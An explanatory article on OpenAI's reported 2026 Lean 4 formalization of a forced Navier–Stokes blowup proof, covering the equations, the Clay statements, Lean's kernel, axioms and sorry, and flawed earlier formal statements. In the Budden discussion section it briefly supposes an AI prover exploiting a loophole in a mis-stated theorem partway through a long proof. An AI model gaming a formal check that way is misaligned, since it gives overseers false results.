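# The Lean 4 formalization of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes singularity proof

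## What did OpenAI release, and what is a Lean proof?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. For about ninety years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys these equations can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. OpenAI released the proof both as a 166-page paper in ordinary mathematical English and as a version in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant. People or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean so that a computer can check every step.

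### The equations

Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, states the equations for an incompressible fluid that fills all of space. In vector form they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

div u = 0

together with a starting condition, u(x, 0) = u₀(x). There are two unknowns: the velocity u(x, t), which is an arrow at each point x and time t, and the pressure p(x, t), which is a number. The first equation is Newton's F = ma for a small parcel of fluid, with the acceleration on the left and the forces on the right.

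- ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed place.
- (u · ∇)u is the change a parcel undergoes because it moves to a place where the fluid flows differently. If the velocity doubles everywhere, this term quadruples, and most of the difficulty of the analysis comes from it.
- ν∆u is the viscous force, the friction between neighbouring parcels. The symbol ∆ (the Laplacian) measures how the velocity at a point differs from the average just around it, and the term pulls the velocity towards that average. The number ν is the viscosity, which is larger for honey than for water.
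- −∇p pushes fluid from high pressure towards low.
- f is the forcing, an external force such as gravity or the push of a propeller.

The second equation means that the fluid is incompressible, so squeezing it in one direction stretches it in another. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

A function is smooth if it has derivatives of every order, so it has no jumps or kinks. Fefferman accepts a solution in the whole of space as physically reasonable only if u and p are smooth at all times from zero onwards and the energy stays bounded, meaning that the integral of |u|² over space never exceeds some fixed constant. (Half of that integral is the kinetic energy of a fluid with density one.)

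A solution blows up, or forms a singularity, when it stops being smooth. An unforced flow that starts smooth stays smooth for at least a short time, which depends on how it starts. If it stops being smooth at a finite time T, the fluid's speed must grow without bound as T approaches. Bounded energy does not rule this out. A region of volume V moving at speed U has an energy of about ½U²V, so if the speed doubles while the region shrinks to an eighth of its volume, the energy halves. OpenAI's solution blows up in this way, as a vortex that narrows while it speeds up.

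Viscosity evens out differences in velocity, which counteracts blow-up, and the open question was whether it always prevents blow-up. Mathematicians have long known that smooth solutions persist in two dimensions, but Fefferman warns that this gives no hint about three, because the main difficulties are absent in two. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that three-dimensional solutions always exist in a generalized sense that does not require the velocity to have derivatives, but he left open whether they stay smooth.

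The smoothness of the force matters as much as the smoothness of the starting flow. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* points out that any incompressible motion, even one that blows up, satisfies the first equation if f is defined as the amount by which the motion fails to satisfy it without a force. In general, this f becomes infinite along with the flow, and a blow-up counts only if f remains smooth through the singular moment. Earlier work had not met that condition. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had proved by 2023 that a version of the Euler equations develops singularities, but with a badly behaved force.

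The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but a real fluid consists of molecules, so a singularity marks a place where the model stops describing the fluid. It does not mean that real water can move infinitely fast. Freiberger (2026) writes in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* that the result does not affect practical uses of the equations.

### The Clay problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for each. For Navier–Stokes, Fefferman's description asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

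- **A.** In the whole of space, without forcing, every suitable smooth starting flow has a smooth solution of bounded energy for all time.
- **B.** The same holds, without the energy condition, for periodic flows, which repeat themselves at regular distances in every direction.
- **C.** In the whole of space, some smooth starting flow and smooth force allow no smooth solution of bounded energy for all time.
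- **D.** Some periodic smooth starting flow and smooth force allow no smooth periodic solution for all time.

OpenAI proved C and D. The written proof establishes C by constructing, for every positive viscosity, a flow that starts from rest under a smooth force. The flow's speed becomes unbounded as time approaches 1, while its energy stays bounded. The force and the flow occupy only a limited region of space, so a periodic version follows from the same construction and proves D. A and B concern fluids with no force acting on them, so a proof of C and D does not refute either. The next section covers the exact conditions on the starting flow and the force, which matter for the Lean version.

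### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), describes the result in plain language and explains how the company got it. OpenAI released the paper and a public code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, with the announcement. The company also said that it does not intend to claim the prize.

The repository holds two formalizations. The Navier–Stokes part proves two theorems, one for the whole of space and one for the periodic case, which the repository's front page identifies with statements C and D. The Euler part accompanies a second paper, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*. It proves that a fluid with no viscosity and no force acting on it can start with a smooth velocity, zero outside a bounded region, and become singular in finite time. This was also a well-known open question, though it is not on the Clay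 Institute's list. Neither result implies the other, because the Navier–Stokes theorems involve both viscosity, which works against a singularity, and a force, which can help produce one.

The front page also names the version of Lean that the code needs (4.34.0-rc2) and gives two commands. The first downloads a prepared copy of Mathlib, the community library of mathematics that the code builds on. The second, `lake build`, compiles the project, which makes Lean check it. There are also instructions for Comparator, a separate tool that checks whether a Lean proof proves a theorem someone else wrote down in advance. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* called the formalization the most important part of the release, because anyone can run the check instead of taking the company's word for the mathematics. John D. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*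 (2026), a blog post from the day after the announcement, said other commentators had missed that the two proofs appeared at the same time.

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On Tuesday 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems, along with some other high-impact problems and a few that they expected to be easier. The model ran as many agents at once, in groups whose members could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups were given statements A and B to prove, and others C and D. One of the problems expected to be easier was the unforced Euler question, which nearly 100 agents settled in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result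 to start from.

A group with about 10,000 agents running at once produced the proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. While the agents were working, OpenAI replaced the model with a further trained version, and it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. By the company's count, the agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave Quanta Magazine an estimate of several million dollars for the computing cost.

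OpenAI's internal model, which the company describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, found the argument. GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified it in Lean in another 17 hours, finishing on 6 September. The rumours turned out to concern work on the forced Euler equations by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. A later section covers the dispute over credit that followed.

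### A Lean proof in two lines

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog, recalls that the original purpose was to prove computer code correct. Mathematicians took it up later, in projects that needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details. A complete Lean theorem can nevertheless be very short:

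```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two propositions, p and q, and assumes a proof, h, that both are true (the symbol ∧ means "and"). The claim, "q and p", follows the last colon. The second line is the proof. It combines the right half of h, which proves q, with the left half, which proves p, in that order.

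Lean treats a proposition as a type, in the programming sense, and a proof as an object of that type. It checks the theorem by checking that the object on the second line has the type stated on the first. If someone writes the two halves in the wrong order, Lean finds a proof of p where it needs a proof of q and reports an error, much as other programming languages reject text where they need a number. The Navier–Stokes theorems are checked the same way, but their statements involve derivatives, integrals and vector fields, and their proofs are vastly longer.

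Nobody writes long proofs entirely in this bare style. Authors mostly use tactics, which are commands that build the proof object for them, for example by simplifying an expression or searching for a fact that finishes a step. Tactics are complicated programs and can contain bugs, so Lean passes every finished proof object to the kernel, a small core program that, according to the Lean reference manual, "does nothing other than check proof terms". If a faulty tactic produces a wrong proof, the kernel should reject it. Lean's logic is also simple enough for outsiders to write their own kernels. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to this part of Lean, says that writing one takes more than an afternoon but is within the reach of a dedicated amateur. Someone who distrusts the official kernel can export a proof and check it with another.

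A theorem about fluids needs real numbers, limits, derivatives and integrals, and in Lean someone must define each of these and prove facts about it before anyone can use it. The Mathlib library already contains much of this work, so authors don't have to start from scratch. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems from 588 contributors. A project that imports Mathlib can use any of them, and the kernel has checked those proofs too.

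### Axioms and sorry

Lean proofs rest on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib normally relies on three. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal after grouping them, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection known to have one, even when no rule specifies which.

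Authors can add their own axioms, but Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. The *Axioms* chapter of the Lean manual declares a false statement as an axiom and derives 2 = 5 from it in one line. The kernel accepts the proof because the conclusion follows from the axiom.

The keyword `sorry` opens a similar hole on purpose. An author who wants to postpone a step writes `sorry` in its place:

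```lean
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := by
  sorry
```

When a proof contains `sorry`, Lean issues a warning and carries on as if the theorem were true. In a large project, this lets one person or AI agent use a result while another is still proving it. A finished proof must not contain `sorry`, because it can stand in for a proof of anything, and even one in a minor lemma leaves a gap in every theorem that depends on that lemma. These gaps are easy to detect because `sorry` uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a given theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. If the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms, the proof has no `sorry` and no added axioms.

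### Checking a proof and finding one

The kernel receives a complete proof and accepts or rejects it, but doesn't help find the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as multiplying two large prime numbers is much easier than recovering them from their product. The search for the Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of agents several days. GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours on a task of intermediate difficulty, writing out the argument in the detail the kernel requires and checking the result. Anyone with the code can now repeat the check without access to either of OpenAI's models.

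For the same reason, the kernel's check doesn't depend on who or what found the proof, or on whether the search was sensible. In a passage quoted in *What is the kernel?*, Adam Chlipala argues that a reader can ignore possible bugs in the search and rely on the small program that checks its result. This is a considerable advantage for proofs by AI systems, because a language model can produce a long, fluent argument with a mistake in the middle that a human referee may need months to find.

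The manual's chapter on validating proofs warns, however, that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement". The kernel would accept a proof that 1 = 1 under the name `navier_stokes_blowup`. Somebody therefore has to read the Lean statement, with all the definitions it depends on, and compare it with Fefferman's.

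## What exactly does the Lean theorem say?

OpenAI presents its two Lean theorems on Navier–Stokes as statements C and D of the Clay problem. Both statements claim that something does not exist, and they share an outline:

*For every viscosity ν > 0, there are a well-behaved starting velocity u₀ and a well-behaved force f for which no well-behaved velocity u and pressure p satisfy the equations at all times t ≥ 0.*

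Fefferman gives "well-behaved" a different meaning for each of the four functions:

| | C (whole space) | D (periodic) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting velocity u₀ | smooth, divergence-free, decays rapidly in space | smooth, divergence-free, repeats at distance 1 in each direction |
| Force f | smooth, decays rapidly in space and time | smooth, repeats in the same way, decays rapidly in time |
| Velocity u | smooth for all t ≥ 0, energy below a fixed bound | smooth for all t ≥ 0, repeats in the same way |
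| Pressure p | smooth for all t ≥ 0 | smooth for all t ≥ 0, repeats in the same way |

A function decays rapidly if it and all its derivatives shrink faster than any power of the distance. In symbols, for every derivative ∂^α and every number K there is a constant C such that

|∂^α u₀(x)| ≤ C (1 + |x|)^(−K)

at every point x. The bell curve e^(−|x|²) passes this test, while 1/(1 + |x|²) fails it at K = 3. For the force, the bound also covers derivatives in time, and 1 + |x| + t replaces 1 + |x| (in D, 1 + t).

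The theorem requires a choice of u₀ and f for which no pair (u, p) works. Finding one flow that blows up is not enough, because a different flow with the same start and the same force might stay smooth. The written proof rules this out with a uniqueness argument, which shows that any smooth solution of bounded energy must match OpenAI's vortex until the vortex blows up at time 1.

Fefferman's words "Take ν > 0" leave it slightly unclear whether one viscosity would be enough. In the whole space it makes no difference. If u, p and f satisfy the equations with viscosity 1, then

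√ν u(x/√ν, t),  ν p(x/√ν, t),  √ν f(x/√ν, t)

satisfy them with viscosity ν, and the singularity forms at the same time. The written proof treats viscosity 1 and gets all the others this way. For periodic flows, this rescaling changes the repeat distance from 1 to √ν. But OpenAI's flow occupies only a bounded region, and Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, use another rescaling that shrinks the flow without changing the viscosity. The shrunken flow fits inside one unit cube, and copies in all the other cubes make it periodic.

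The condition that the pressure repeats comes from an erratum at the end of Fefferman's text. A pressure that rises steadily in one direction has the same gradient everywhere, so it can accelerate the whole fluid. The velocity still repeats, but the fluid drifts past a force that stays fixed in space, and a force that would produce a singularity in a fluid at rest may not do so if the fluid is drifting. Without the erratum, a proof of D would have to rule out every such drift. In C, the energy bound rules out these drifts because a uniform drift through infinite space has infinite energy.

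### The repository's summary

The front page of OpenAI's repository summarizes each theorem in one sentence. The summary covers every positive viscosity and requires smooth data, with the energy bound in the whole space and periodicity on the torus. (The torus is a cube with its opposite faces joined, so every function on it, including the pressure, is automatically periodic.) *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (Wang, 2026) also describes the release as forced breakdown in both settings.

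The summary mentions smoothness but not decay, and without decay the whole-space claim would be easy to prove. Take a smooth, divergence-free velocity pattern w(x) that is zero outside some ball, and let the fluid move with velocity t·w(x). With zero pressure, this motion satisfies the equations if the force is

f = w + t²(w · ∇)w − νt∆w.

The force is smooth and the flow stays smooth for all time, but the flow's energy grows like t². The initial velocity and the force determine the flow, so no other smooth solution has bounded energy. The claim therefore holds even though the flow has no singularity. Fefferman's decay condition excludes this force because it grows with time.

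OpenAI's written proof easily meets the decay conditions, since u₀ is zero and the force vanishes outside a bounded region and a bounded time interval. For a Lean theorem to count as C, its statement must include these conditions.

The front page describes the Navier–Stokes theorems only as non-existence results. In the written theorem, the fluid's speed also becomes unbounded. For the Euler equations, the front page does describe the singularity, in which the largest value of the velocity and its first derivatives grows without bound and the time integral of the maximum vorticity (the local rate of spin) diverges.

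### What C looks like in Lean

The code below illustrates how C can look in Lean. It is not OpenAI's code. It follows the outline of a Lean version of Fefferman's four statements in Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems stated in Lean. OpenAI's definitions have other names, such as `VelocityField` and `PressureField` in the code quoted in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026).

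The sketch starts with some vocabulary:

```lean
import Mathlib
open Set MeasureTheory Function
open scoped ContDiff

abbrev Space := EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3)

def future : Set (ℝ × Space) := Ici 0 ×ˢ univ

noncomputable def divergence (w : Space → Space) (x : Space) : ℝ :=
  ∑ i, fderiv ℝ w x (EuclideanSpace.single i 1) i
```

`Space` is ordinary three-dimensional space, and `future` is the set of all pairs of a time t ≥ 0 and a point in space. `fderiv ℝ w x` is the derivative of w at x, which maps a small displacement to the resulting change in w. Applying it to the unit vector in direction i and taking coordinate i of the result gives ∂wᵢ/∂xᵢ. Summing over the three directions gives the divergence.

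Next come the conditions on the starting velocity and the force:

```lean
structure GoodStart (u₀ : Space → Space) : Prop where
  smooth : ContDiff ℝ ∞ u₀
  div_free : ∀ x, divergence u₀ x = 0
  decay : ∀ m K : ℕ, ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ x,
    (1 + ‖x‖) ^ K * ‖iteratedFDeriv ℝ m u₀ x‖ ≤ C

structure GoodForce (f : ℝ → Space → Space) : Prop where
  smooth : ContDiffOn ℝ ∞ (uncurry f) future
  decay : ∀ m K : ℕ, ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ t ≥ (0 : ℝ), ∀ x,
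    (1 + ‖x‖ + t) ^ K *
      ‖iteratedFDerivWithin ℝ m (uncurry f) future (t, x)‖ ≤ C
```

Each `structure` lists conditions that a function must satisfy. ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". `ContDiff ℝ ∞` means that a function is smooth. The `decay` lines are Fefferman's bounds with the power of the distance moved to the left-hand side. They bound all derivatives of order m together, whereas Fefferman bounds each partial derivative separately. This changes the bounds by at most a constant factor, which can be included in C. `uncurry f` is f as a function of the pair (t, x), so its derivatives include those in time.

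The longest definition is that of a solution:

```lean
structure IsSolution (ν : ℝ) (u₀ : Space → Space)
    (f : ℝ → Space → Space)
    (u : ℝ → Space → Space) (p : ℝ → Space → ℝ) : Prop where
  smooth_u : ContDiffOn ℝ ∞ (uncurry u) future
  smooth_p : ContDiffOn ℝ ∞ (uncurry p) future
  start : u 0 = u₀
  newton : ∀ t ≥ (0 : ℝ), ∀ x,
    derivWithin (fun s => u s x) (Ici 0) t + fderiv ℝ (u t) x (u t x) =
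      ν • Laplacian.laplacian (u t) x - gradient (p t) x + f t x
  div_free : ∀ t ≥ (0 : ℝ), ∀ x, divergence (u t) x = 0
  finite_energy : ∀ t ≥ (0 : ℝ), Integrable (fun x => ‖u t x‖ ^ 2)
  bounded_energy : ∃ E : ℝ, ∀ t ≥ (0 : ℝ), (∫ x, ‖u t x‖ ^ 2) ≤ E
```

The `newton` line is the first Navier–Stokes equation. Its first term is ∂u/∂t, which `derivWithin … (Ici 0)` computes using only times t ≥ 0, because at time 0 there is no earlier flow to compare with. The second term, (u · ∇)u, is the derivative of the velocity in the direction of the velocity. The two energy lines together make up Fefferman's energy condition.

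The theorem itself is short:

```lean
theorem breakdown (ν : ℝ) (hν : 0 < ν) :
    ∃ u₀ f, GoodStart u₀ ∧ GoodForce f ∧
      ¬ ∃ u p, IsSolution ν u₀ f u p := by
  sorry
```

The viscosity ν and the assumption that it is positive come before the colon, so the theorem covers every ν > 0. The rest follows the order of Fefferman's statement C: there are u₀ and f that satisfy their conditions, and for which no u and p satisfy theirs (¬ means "not"). Here `sorry` stands in for the proof. The version for D replaces decay in space with periodicity conditions, drops the energy conditions, and requires both u and p to be periodic.

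### How the definitions can go wrong

C says that no solution exists for some permitted start and force, so mistakes in the two kinds of checklist have opposite effects. If `GoodStart` or `GoodForce` accepts too much, or `IsSolution` accepts too little, the Lean theorem becomes easier to prove than C, and a proof of it may establish nothing about fluids. If `IsSolution` accepts too much, the theorem becomes harder to prove. A proof would still imply C, but there might be no proof. For example, Fefferman cites a theorem that every permitted start and force have a weak solution, a generalized kind that Leray introduced. If `IsSolution` accepted weak solutions, the Lean theorem would be false.

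Mathlib's default values make such mistakes easier. A Lean function must return a value for every input, so Mathlib defines `fderiv` to be 0 where a function has no derivative, and the integral of a non-integrable function to be 0. Lean users call these junk values. They are harmless in a theorem that also assumes differentiability or integrability, but a definition that omits the assumption can mean something different from what its author intended.

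Without the `smooth` line in `GoodStart`, the theorem would be trivial. Lean assigns 0 to derivatives that don't exist, so a velocity that is jagged at every point would have divergence 0 and count as incompressible. Its derivatives would also satisfy the decay bounds. But no smooth solution can begin with a jagged velocity, so this starting velocity alone would prove the theorem. A force with a sudden jump would have the same effect if `GoodForce` allowed it, because smooth u and p require a smooth f.

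In `IsSolution` the same junk value works against the theorem. Suppose `smooth_u` is missing, and take OpenAI's own data, with u₀ = 0 and a force that is zero at time 0. Choose a velocity pattern g(x) that is jagged at every point and fades with distance. Set p = 0, let u be zero at time 0, and for t > 0 let

u(x, t) = g(x) + ∫₀ᵗ f(x, s) ds.

This u is nowhere differentiable in space, so Lean computes (u · ∇)u, ∆u and the divergence as 0. The equation reduces to ∂u/∂t = f, which u satisfies. Its energy stays bounded, and it meets every remaining condition on the checklist. This nonsensical flow would therefore count as a solution for all time, and OpenAI's force would no longer be an example of breakdown.

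The junk value for integrals can only make C harder to prove, because the one integral in the statement measures the energy of a candidate solution. Without `finite_energy`, a flow with infinite energy would have a Lean integral of 0 and would satisfy `bounded_energy`. Uniform drifts would then count as solutions, and a proof of C would have to rule them out. The same omission would make A too weak, because A states that a solution exists, and one with infinite energy would be enough to prove it. Formal Conjectures prevents this with a separate integrability condition.

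### Budden's claim and an earlier formal version

Lean users had already found mistakes of this kind in a published version of the problem. In March 2025, *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems* (Joseph, 2025) announced LeanMillenniumPrizeProblems, a repository intended to state the seven problems in Lean without proving them. Joseph warned that he was not a mathematician and asked for corrections.

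Kim Morrison replied within two hours that the final Navier–Stokes statement had its quantifiers in the wrong place. It was that a solution either exists or breaks down for one particular setup, but it should have been that solutions exist for all setups or break down for at least one. Mario Carneiro then asked whether the corrected form could be proved by logic alone, as an instance of "P or not P". Morrison agreed and said that a prize-winner has to pick one of the two halves and prove it. Morrison also warned that anyone can override a default value in a Lean structure.

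The repository came up again in January 2026 because of David Budden, who claimed to have a Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations always behave well. Freeman (2026), in *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, asked on the Lean community's forum where to follow the discussion. Kevin Buzzard replied that he had considered the matter over since the first day, when Budden posted code that did not compile. Jason Rute, who had looked at Budden's public files, thought Budden had never had anything resembling a working proof.

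Tomas Skrivan looked instead at the formal statement that Budden said he was using, the one in Joseph's repository. In that version, each solution had a real number T, the time until which it lasted, and a solution for all time was one with T equal to infinity. No real number equals infinity, so nothing could count as a solution for all time. Mirek Olšák proved this in Lean with four short commands.

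Skrivan suspected a second flaw, which Olšák also proved. Each solution also came with a domain, the set on which it had to satisfy the equations. The code gave the intended domain only as a default value, so anyone could replace it with the empty set, where every equation holds because there are no points to check. Any solution that broke down at time T therefore had a "successor" that lasted until T + 1, so breakdown was impossible under the code's definitions.

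A flaw like the one in T would have made a result like OpenAI's meaningless. With that definition, "no solution exists for all time" is true of every fluid, even one at rest with no force acting on it, so an AI system could have proved breakdown in moments. Skrivan worried about a subtler case, in which an AI uses such a loophole in the middle of a long proof that otherwise looks reasonable.

The next day Skrivan posted a new Lean draft, which removed T and the domain. But the draft did not require the starting velocity to be divergence-free, which made breakdown trivial to prove. For example, no solution can start from a smooth velocity that flows outwards from a point and fades with distance, because a solution must have zero divergence at every t > 0 and therefore, by continuity, at t = 0. The version now in Formal Conjectures includes the missing condition.

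These mistakes are easy to make. In the same discussion, Yaël Dillies, who reviews contributions to Formal Conjectures, admitted accepting wrong statements the week before. The independent review of OpenAI's theorem includes comparing the Lean statement with the mathematical claim, but it was incomplete when *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) appeared in September.

### The unforced problem

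While writing his draft, Skrivan noticed that existence and breakdown in the Clay problem are not exact opposites, because only C and D allow a force. If A is false, then some smooth initial velocity has no smooth solution without a force, and since zero is a permitted force, C is true. So at least one of A and C must be true, and the same goes for B and D. But C being true does not imply that A is false, so the proof of C leaves A open.

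*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that many people mean A and B when they speak of the Navier–Stokes problem. Fefferman says the choice of four statements is meant to give "reasonable leeway to solvers". He told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

OpenAI cannot simply switch off the force in its construction shortly before the singularity. If the force were zero from some time t₁ < 1 on, the flow at t₁ would be a smooth starting velocity that blows up without any force, and A would be false. In the written proof, OpenAI uses the force to start small pulses on ever finer scales, right up to the singular time.

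Making the force very weak doesn't settle A either, as the work of Cao and colleagues shows. They shrink OpenAI's flow by a factor ε, which multiplies its speeds by 1/ε, its duration by ε² and the force by 1/ε³. The force becomes stronger at its peak, but it acts in a much smaller volume for a much shorter time. One common measure of its total size takes the square root of the integral of |f|² over space at each moment and adds this up over time. It changes by a factor of

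ε^(−3) · ε^(3/2) · ε² = ε^(1/2),

which goes to zero with ε. Cao and colleagues then insert the shrunken vortex into any given smooth flow, after bringing the fluid to rest in a small region around it. Measured in this way, an arbitrarily small change to the force is enough to make any smooth flow break down by any chosen time. The result depends on the measure. If it gives enough weight to the force's derivatives (half a derivative or more, in the technical sense), a sufficiently small force cannot break a fluid that starts from rest. And as ε goes to zero the vortex shrinks away along with its force, so the limit is an ordinary smooth flow and not an unforced singularity.

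Mathematicians know much less about A and B without forcing. Fefferman notes that both hold when the starting velocity is small enough. Wang mentions a Lean proof by Uda that the unforced three-dimensional equations have Leray's weak solutions for all time. These solutions may not be smooth, so the proof doesn't establish A or B.

Petrillo and Glimm (2026), in *The Positive Defect Problem*, propose a target for anyone who wants to refute B. In a smooth unforced flow, viscosity accounts for all the kinetic energy that the fluid loses. They ask for a weak solution with a smooth periodic start that loses more than that between two times s and t:

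E(s) − E(t) − ν ∫ₛᵗ ‖∇u‖² dt′ > 0,

where E is the kinetic energy and the integral, multiplied by ν, is the energy that viscosity removes. The surplus would have to pass into ever smaller eddies and vanish there. Such a flow would have a singularity, so B would be false. A flow might also blow up without losing energy in this way, so the target may be harder than the problem itself.

Petrillo and Glimm give a physical reason to doubt that such a flow exists. At a fixed viscosity, turbulence passes energy down only to eddies of a certain size, below which viscosity turns all of it into heat. In their twelve computer simulations, energy stopped moving to smaller scales at about that size. They treat this as evidence against the existence of such a flow, not as a disproof. They also checked their implications in Lean, but their library contains no Navier–Stokes object. Its theorems are about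 sequences and functions of time, and the link to fluids consists of assumptions that a reader has to check separately.

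## How does the written proof produce a singularity?

The written proof begins with a vortex whose speed becomes infinite. It then works out what force this motion would need, and changes the motion until that force is smooth. Making the force smooth takes up most of the 166 pages. Finally, a uniqueness argument shows that no other flow can avoid the singularity.

*Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) rewrites the construction in two parts totaling more than 280 pages. Part I builds the vortex, and Part II makes its force smooth. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics, but they explain several steps more fully than the original does.

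### The shrinking vortex

In the middle of the vortex, fluid spirals in towards a vertical axis and leaves along it, upwards above a dividing layer and downwards below. This outflow makes room for more fluid to move in. The fluid spins faster as it nears the axis, for the same reason skaters do when they pull in their arms. Without friction, a parcel of fluid keeps its angular momentum, which is its distance from the axis times the speed at which it circles. Viscosity carries some of this angular momentum back out, but the inflow brings in enough to keep the core speeding up.

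Let τ = 1 − t be the time left before the singularity. Up to constant factors, the size and speed of the core follow powers of τ:

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Radius | τ^(1/2) |
| Height | τ^(1/2 − h) |
| Speed around and along the axis | τ^(−1/2 − h) |

Here h is a fixed positive number below 1/100. The speed has a negative exponent, so it grows without bound as τ goes to zero. The volume is about the radius squared times the height, or τ^(3/2 − h), and the energy is about the volume times the speed squared:

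τ^(3/2 − h) · τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h).

This exponent is positive, so the energy of the core goes to zero. For example, if h = 0.005 and the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the speed grows about 105-fold but the volume shrinks about 950,000-fold, so the energy falls to about 1/87 of what it was.

A similar calculation gives the rate at which viscosity turns energy into heat. This rate is about the volume times (speed/radius)², or τ^(−1/2 − 3h). It becomes infinite at the singularity, but its integral over time is finite, so the flow doesn't need an infinite supply of energy.

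The radius has the exponent 1/2 because of viscosity. In a core of radius √τ, the inflow and the viscous friction both act at a rate of about 1/τ, so they stay in balance as the core shrinks. If h were zero, the vortex would keep exactly the same shape. Leray's 1934 work prompted a search for such solutions, but Lei and Ren cite later theorems that rule out those meeting certain size or energy conditions in an unforced fluid.

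With h above zero, the core becomes more slender as it shrinks. OpenAI's announcement compares the core to spaghetti, but its proportions change extremely slowly. The ratio of height to radius is τ^(−h), so even with h = 1/100 it doubles only when the remaining time τ shrinks by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. A positive h is useful mainly because it makes some terms in the equations slightly smaller than others, so the proof can deal with the largest first.

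Few specialists expected a singularity to form in a viscous fluid. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed in a Navier–Stokes singularity, although many believed in one for the Euler equations. Opinion began to change in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo studied Euler flow in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions.

### Why the force is the hard part

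With viscosity 1, the force that a motion u with pressure p needs is

R(u, p) = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − ∆u + ∇p,

which OpenAI calls the residual. In the core, the velocity changes by about its own size in a time τ, so ∂u/∂t is about τ^(−3/2 − h). It becomes infinite at the singularity, and so do the other terms. Since the force has to stay smooth through t = 1, the infinities must cancel in the sum, and also in every derivative of the sum.

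OpenAI's proof makes the residual flat at the singular point, which means that the residual and all its derivatives shrink faster than any power of the distance to that point in space and time. For example, e^(−1/τ) is flat at τ = 0, and at τ = 0.01 it is already about 4 × 10^(−44). It would not be enough for the residual to stay bounded or even to go to zero, because a residual of √τ goes to zero but its rate of change becomes infinite.

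### The self-similar background

The construction starts with a flow that solves the equations approximately. OpenAI describes it in units that shrink with the vortex. The basic unit is a quantity q, which is comparable to τ in the core and increases with the distance z above or below the middle. The rescaled radius and height are

X = r²/(2q) and η = z/q^(1/2 − h).

The speed around the axis is q^(−1/2 − h) E(X, η), and the speed along it is q^(−1/2 − h) U(X, η). The functions E and U do not change with time, so the flow looks the same at different moments after rescaling, which is called self-similarity. E and U also determine everything else, since incompressibility fixes the flow towards the axis and the pressure has to supply the centripetal force that keeps the fluid circling.

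The flow has three regions. In the core, around the axis, E and U solve the equations to leading order. In the exterior, far from the axis, the fluid only circles the axis, more slowly at larger distances, and only viscosity changes its speed. This exterior flow solves the equations exactly without any force. The two flows must join in a ring-shaped region between them, the annulus, where the background fails to satisfy the equations by an amount that becomes infinite.

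OpenAI expresses the missing force as a stress, meaning a transport of momentum from one place to another. If R_θ is the residual in the direction around the axis, the corresponding stress at radius r is

T_θ(r) = −(1/r²) ∫₀ʳ s² R_θ(s) ds.

A similar formula gives T_z, the outward transport of axial momentum. The stress vanishes beyond the annulus only if the integral over all radii is zero. Physically, the missing force must exert no net torque, so it only moves angular momentum between rings of fluid. Waves inside the annulus can move angular momentum this way, but they cannot create it.

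The integral at one radius depends on the flow at all smaller radii, so a change near the axis could affect everything further out. OpenAI shows that only five running totals matter, such as the total angular momentum and the total flow along the axis up to a given radius. If two inner flows have the same five totals at some radius, and the same velocities around and along the axis beyond it, then the pressure, the radial flow and the stress beyond it are also the same.

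In Part I, Lei and Ren use this to build the flow from the outside in. They begin with a provisional flow given by simple formulas, with U = 4η and E proportional to X^(1/10)/(1 + η²) in the inner part. This flow is not smooth at the axis, but it determines the pressure required there. They then construct a smooth core with that pressure, join it to the outer flow, and add small bumps to the velocity to restore the five totals to their original values. Lei and Ren also add a simplified linear model of the core, which explains why the axial speed on the axis has the form 4η plus a constant.

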